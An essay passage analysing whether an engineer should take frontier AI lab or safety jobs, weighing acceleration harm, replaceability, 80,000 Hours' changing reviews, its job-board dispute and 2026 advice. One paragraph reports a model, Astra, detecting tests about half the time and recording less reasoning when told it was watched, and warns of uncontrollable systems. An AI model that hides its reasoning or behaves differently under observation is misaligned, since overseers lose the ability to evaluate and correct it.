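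The harm done by each day of acceleration is as uncertain as the number of days. Christiano thinks speeding up AI progress by a week did little harm in 2018, because few people were then working on the risk and most useful safety work will happen when systems are closer to being dangerous. He is right if the safety field grows in response to what AI can do. In that case, faster progress also brings forward the field's growth, and the lost week comes from the early years, when little was happening. But if the field grows at its own pace, AGI arrives a week sooner and the lost week comes from the end, when the most people are working on safety. A week with 1,100 people working on safety contains eleven times as much work as a week with 100. Expert 6 thinks the field's growth is at least partly independent of progress in capabilities.

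*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason to think lost days matter a lot. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it, so they will have learned less about safety by the time models reach each level of capability. Christiano's reason for thinking lost time matters little is much weaker for work that Ruth does now, because the field is no longer tiny and powerful systems may be close.

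The two sides also disagree about how much RLHF improves safety. Christiano thinks it was a necessary first step, but says that improving it isn't automatically good and that research should address important failures. Critics worry that RLHF trains models to hide their problems, and that a company with a polite chatbot will feel less need to seek deeper solutions. If they are right, the safety gain could be zero or negative, which wouldn't justify any acceleration of capabilities.

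An ordinary safety job passes the rule fairly comfortably. Suppose Ruth's work on a safety team sped up the labs a tenth as much as the average lab job does, or two minutes a year. Her eight hours of safety effort would be worth it unless a minute of acceleration did as much harm as 240 minutes of the field's effort did good. Even if she sped up the labs as much as the average employee, the break-even figure would be the 24 minutes worked out earlier. The infrastructure job would speed up the labs and add almost nothing to safety, so it fails the rule unless she counts what she would learn, earn or influence there.

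Christiano similarly argues that safety researchers as a whole should account for a small share of AI progress, because they are a small share of the people working on AI and mostly aren't trying to speed it up. But he accepts that the details of a particular case can change this conclusion, and a few projects like RLHF may account for most of the speedup from safety work. Ruth is more likely to start such a project as a researcher with a new training method than as an engineer improving a classifier, and she might not realise she had done so until a company had built a product on it.

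## How career advisers have weighed the two concerns

Ruth could ask a career adviser instead of making these estimates herself. 80,000 Hours became much more cautious about lab jobs between 2023 and 2024, and critics have publicly challenged its choice of which ones to advertise. Much of its advice draws on the 11 anonymous experts whose arguments appear in earlier sections.

### The survey of experts

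80,000 Hours asked 22 people for their views on jobs that advance AI capabilities. It chose the people it thought would be best informed, and knew that they held a range of views. Eleven replied, and it published their answers in full with minor edits. It considers the answers a reasonable picture of the range of views among all 22.

A survey like this is a good way to collect arguments. Anonymity probably helped people speak freely about companies that employ them or their friends. The answers also show why informed people disagree. Experts 3 and 8, for instance, differ over how much lost time matters.

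The survey can't show how common each view is. Three of the 11 broadly opposed capabilities jobs, but 80,000 Hours wanted variety, so it may have included more people with unusual views than a random sample would. Even among the 22, anywhere from three to 14 could be opposed, because nobody knows what the other 11 would have said. Because the answers are anonymous, readers also can't tell whether an expert owns shares in a lab. All of them wrote before June 2023, so they couldn't consider what the labs have done since.

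80,000 Hours ran one follow-up survey before its first review of lab jobs and another before the rewrite. Neither review includes figures from them.

### The reviews of 2023 and 2024

80,000 Hours kept its overall verdict of "it's complicated" in 2024, but it changed much of the advice underneath.

| | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities jobs | Many, especially junior ones, do no harm and could do good | Most speed up AI, and this may be their main effect |
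| Jobs to avoid without strong trust in the company | Making large models cheaper to train, marketing, commercialisation, fundraising | Nearly all jobs that aren't aimed at reducing risk, including HR and operations |
| Leading labs | Seem reasonably inclined towards safety | Vary in how responsible they are, with particular concerns about OpenAI |
| Replaceability | No discussion | A weak excuse for harmful work |
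| Harmful jobs that lead to more good later | Sometimes worth recommending, as a guess | Worth being wary of, but not always wrong |

In the earlier review, 80,000 Hours also said that advancing capabilities was probably harmful overall. It still approved of many junior jobs because it thought people just starting out would have little effect, good or bad, and would learn a lot. It added that the line between capabilities and safety research was very blurry and that people had a poor record of predicting which research would later help safety, but it left that argument out of the rewrite.

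The change matters less to Ruth than to many of her future colleagues. The 2023 list of jobs to avoid already included making large models more efficient to train, so under both versions of the advice she should turn down the infrastructure offer unless she strongly trusts the lab. But a junior engineer who wanted to build chatbot features could have found some encouragement in 2023. A year later, 80,000 Hours would have advised the same engineer against the job unless they trusted the company enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good".

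80,000 Hours decided to update the review in May 2024 because events of the previous year had made it more worried about lab jobs. The events it describes are all from OpenAI, and include Altman's return and the resignations from the superalignment team. It also notes that Altman had seemed willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit mission wouldn't have bound them. OpenAI had also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed, until a public outcry in May 2024 made it stop.

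80,000 Hours argues that trouble at OpenAI is also a reason to be warier of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because they all face the same commercial pressure to build more powerful AI quickly, which will push them to behave more alike. It still expects some companies to be much more responsible than others. It suggests judging them by costly actions, such as large expenditures and corporate deals, because the people who work at a company are selected for believing in it. It also recommends AI Lab Watch, a website that scored the labs on safety and ranked Anthropic first at the time.

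Readers have some reason to check that ranking themselves. 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours still advises against most jobs at Anthropic.

80,000 Hours was still using the August 2024 version in September 2026, including a list of leading companies "as of summer 2024". It had made small additions, such as a note on OpenAI's legal struggle to end the nonprofit's direct control of the company. But its advice on which companies to trust did not account for the Hugging Face breach or the pauses in training that followed.

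### The passage on replaceability

In the rewrite, 80,000 Hours briefly replies to people who say that, with so many applicants for lab jobs, it makes no difference who does a slightly harmful one. It first argues that the offer itself is a reason to believe Ruth would do the work better than the next person. That is true, but by the earlier estimate the difference is small. It doesn't mention what the runner-up would do next, although Ruth's effect depends mostly on that.

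The 80,000 Hours passage also takes high salaries and fast hiring as signs that the companies are short of talent. A shortage is better evidence that the runner-up would find a job at another lab than that Ruth is much better than the runner-up. It supports 80,000 Hours' conclusion, but for a reason the passage leaves out.

80,000 Hours then makes the basic argument that giving a company more talent means more work gets done. The supply-and-demand model described earlier supports this, although Todd estimates that an extra worker adds only 0.2 to 0.8 of a job.

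The passage's last practical argument is that replaceability is "usually too hard to model" to be an important factor. But a factor can be hard to model and still be large, and the preceding arguments are rough models of replaceability. Still, the advice works reasonably well if Ruth only wants to know whether a job is harmful, because she can usually answer that without knowing how much to discount the harm.

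She does need the discount to weigh the harm against a benefit that the runner-up wouldn't provide in her place, such as her skills. Suppose the infrastructure job does ten units of harm, and what she learns there later lets her do five units of good that nobody else would have done. If her taking the job adds a fifth of a job overall, she causes two units of harm and comes out ahead, but if it adds four-fifths, she causes eight and comes out behind.

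80,000 Hours discusses accepting a risk of harm to gain career capital in a footnote that quotes Expert 8. It is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions, and it generally recommends trying hard to build the same career capital elsewhere. But it thinks a complete ban would be too dogmatic, since many worthwhile plans involve some risk of harm. It offers no general rule and advises readers to think carefully and talk to other people. In 2023 it discussed the same problem in the main text and guessed that it was sometimes right to recommend jobs that could harmfully advance capabilities.

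It is less clear whether 80,000 Hours holds safety jobs to the same standard. It doesn't tell applicants for safety jobs to subtract what the runner-up would have done, which is consistent with its view that applicants for capabilities jobs shouldn't either. It also thinks both kinds of employer struggle to find people, citing the labs' pay and growth and the skill, experience and understanding that risk-reducing jobs require. But it mentions the large number of applicants only when discussing harmful work, although safety jobs attract hundreds too. An applicant who took the review at face value could easily overestimate how much they would add to a safety team.

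Conor Barnes, who runs 80,000 Hours' job board, has given two reasons why safety employers say they need people while strong applicants keep getting rejected. In an EA Forum reply collected in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that many applicants have great credentials but lack the specific skills or field knowledge a job needs, and that an organisation working on a problem that needs more people may lack the managers to take them on. A lack of managers wouldn't make the runner-up any weaker than Ruth, so it isn't evidence that hiring her would add a lot.

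### The dispute over the job board

In May 2023 Remmelt, who later argued that safety research at the labs does net harm, complained to 80,000 Hours about its job board. 80,000 Hours listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety and described the board's positions as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. Several of the posts seemed to Remmelt to have little to do with safety, including those for an IT support engineer and a full-stack engineer to build and deploy powerful AI products at OpenAI, and for a product manager and a "prompt engineer and librarian" at Anthropic. Remmelt suspected that more than half of the board's users knew little about either company's record.

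80,000 Hours removed one full-stack engineering post on a team handling human data because it looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advert. Nine months later Remmelt made the complaint public, and 80,000 Hours also removed the prompt engineer post, which it now thought fell below its standard. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 2023 review, defended the remaining posts, saying that working at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers and that the board listed only jobs consistent with the review.

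That defence works only if applicants read the review. 80,000 Hours had linked to it from the labs' descriptions on its job board, but had accidentally deleted the links a few weeks before Remmelt's public post and hadn't noticed. It put them back, but Remmelt thought many people would still click straight through to the application.

The dispute grew after the news about OpenAI's agreements with departing staff. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, published that July, Raemon (2024) asked 80,000 Hours to stop advertising any job at the company. Raemon didn't think everyone should refuse to work there, but argued that doing good at OpenAI would take a lot of skill and background knowledge, which a job board can't select for. Raemon also pointed out that the first safety staff to leave had probably signed the agreements, so their silence wasn't much evidence that they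 approved of the company.

Barnes replied that he had also lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first. The job board had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs the company advertised. He thought these roles could do good even at a reckless company. A security engineer could prevent theft of its models, for instance, and a safety researcher could do important work even if managers prioritized capabilities.

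Raemon accepted that the case for security jobs was reasonable but doubted that 80,000 Hours could identify real safety jobs. OpenAI had advertised for an alignment researcher to write fast training code, run machine-learning experiments and advance what language models can do. Raemon put a 60% chance on this being mostly a capabilities job with only nominal attention to alignment. Barnes relied more on the team's description of its goals, but he would consider dropping a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year or rewrote its goals to focus less on safety.

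Barnes's publication test is better than trusting a job advert, but a team could pass it with research that mainly improves the company's products. Raemon objected mainly that Barnes still trusted OpenAI's own descriptions after the company had broken its promise of computing power. For Ruth's safeguards offer, the team's published work and the computing power it actually receives would both be better evidence than the advert.

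Other commenters applied replaceability to the job adverts themselves. One argued that OpenAI would fill its posts anyway, so it was better to send applicants who cared about safety. Another, Elizabeth, asked who would do good work at OpenAI but needed 80,000 Hours to tell them about the job. Because OpenAI was so famous, she expected the listing mainly to persuade hesitant people, who would assume that 80,000 Hours approved. Barnes said the job board didn't endorse the organisations it listed, but he took the concern seriously and changed the wording of the board's warnings within two days.

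80,000 Hours can also influence many engineers, so it can't argue, as Ruth might, that only one engineer's work is at stake. If it persuaded a hundred engineers to join labs, and each sped up capabilities by the earlier average of 20 minutes per year of work, together they would speed them up by about 33 hours a year. A later critic said that its approval of lab jobs had drawn principled people away from universities, leaving fewer independent academics to criticise the companies and advise governments.

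Barnes says the board still includes some jobs for the career capital they offer. Ruth therefore can't assume that the work in a listed job itself reduces risk.

### Advice given in 2026

80,000 Hours now gives timing more weight in its advice. In 2025 it narrowed its focus to the risks of advanced AI, and acknowledged that this was a bet that might fail. Todd has since published a careers book, also called *80,000 Hours*, based on 15 years of advising people. Hindustan Times' *Why traditional career advice is failing Gen Z* praises him for studying careers from the bottom of the ladder instead of collecting tips from people at the top.

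In an interview recorded in May 2026 about the book, 80,000 Hours discussed how people should weigh the urgency of the risks against their career stage. New graduates have far less influence than senior government officials, so they have more reason to build skills first. Ruth has eight years of experience and two safety offers, so she is closer to the point where she should use the skills she has.

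Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts episodes of the organisation's podcast, is more insistent. When people asked her whether they should move into AI safety, she used to say "Yeah, maybe", because many of them were already doing important work. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, she now urges everyone who can help to make the move. She thinks companies are close to handing AI development over to their own models, and that within 12 to 18 months they could have systems that are smarter than people in every way and that nobody can control or switch off. She admits there may be more time.

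If Rodriguez is right, the case for taking the infrastructure job to learn from it mostly fails, because Ruth would still be building training systems when the best chance to use her skills for safety had passed. If Rodriguez is wrong, Ruth would lose relatively little by acting on the warning, because she could still learn a lot in a safety job.

However, a general call for recruits makes each new recruit more replaceable unless safety organisations can also create more jobs. Thousands of people could answer such a call, but MATS found that many teams lack the senior staff to supervise them. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* spreads the demand across more kinds of work by encouraging people with experience in journalism, operations, events and government to use it in AI safety. It points out that a group made up only of researchers might produce a lot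 of research that never reaches the right readers. But operations jobs also attract many applicants, so someone who changes field can't assume that a less technical job will be easier to get.

Hard-to-fill jobs may be easier to find in government. 80,000 Hours lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute first among its alternatives to the labs, and says they struggle to recruit because they can't match the labs' pay. If their next-best applicants are weaker as a result, a strong engineer would add more there than at a lab. Ruth might find this route harder after a few years at a lab, because governments and independent evaluators may worry about applicants with a financial stake in an AI company.

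80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people at frontier companies that they have rare expertise and influence that "may disappear soon", and gives examples of people who have used theirs. Jade Leung, who used to lead governance work at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's policy research and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. Current OpenAI employees also raised concerns about the company's political activities and won some clarifications and commitments. These examples are weak evidence that an infrastructure engineer could expect similar influence, because 80,000 Hours picked them for having gone well and both of the people it names worked on policy or governance.

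Its podcast has also made the 2024 exception for trusted companies harder to apply. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez credits OpenAI for pausing its biggest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, was so good at hacking. But Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. By her account, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI's rules also let it relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

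Rodriguez argues that no company wants to slow down first, because its rivals would then win customers, investors and researchers. This incentive applies to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. An engineer who agrees with her would struggle to trust any frontier lab enough to take one of the jobs that 80,000 Hours warns against.

Rogero, who advises engineers independently of 80,000 Hours, makes no exception for trusted companies or safety teams. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, he argues that building an aligned superintelligence would take vastly more resources than building one that merely works, and that the labs spend most of their resources on the latter. He doesn't expect one more safety researcher to improve the odds much, even one who resists the company's incentives. But by the same reasoning, one more safety researcher wouldn't speed up the lab much. To rule out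 the safeguards job, Rogero would have to show that its small harm outweighs its small benefit, while 80,000 Hours guesses that the benefit is often greater. They disagree less about the nonprofit offer, since 80,000 Hours names FAR.AI among the places to work instead of a lab.
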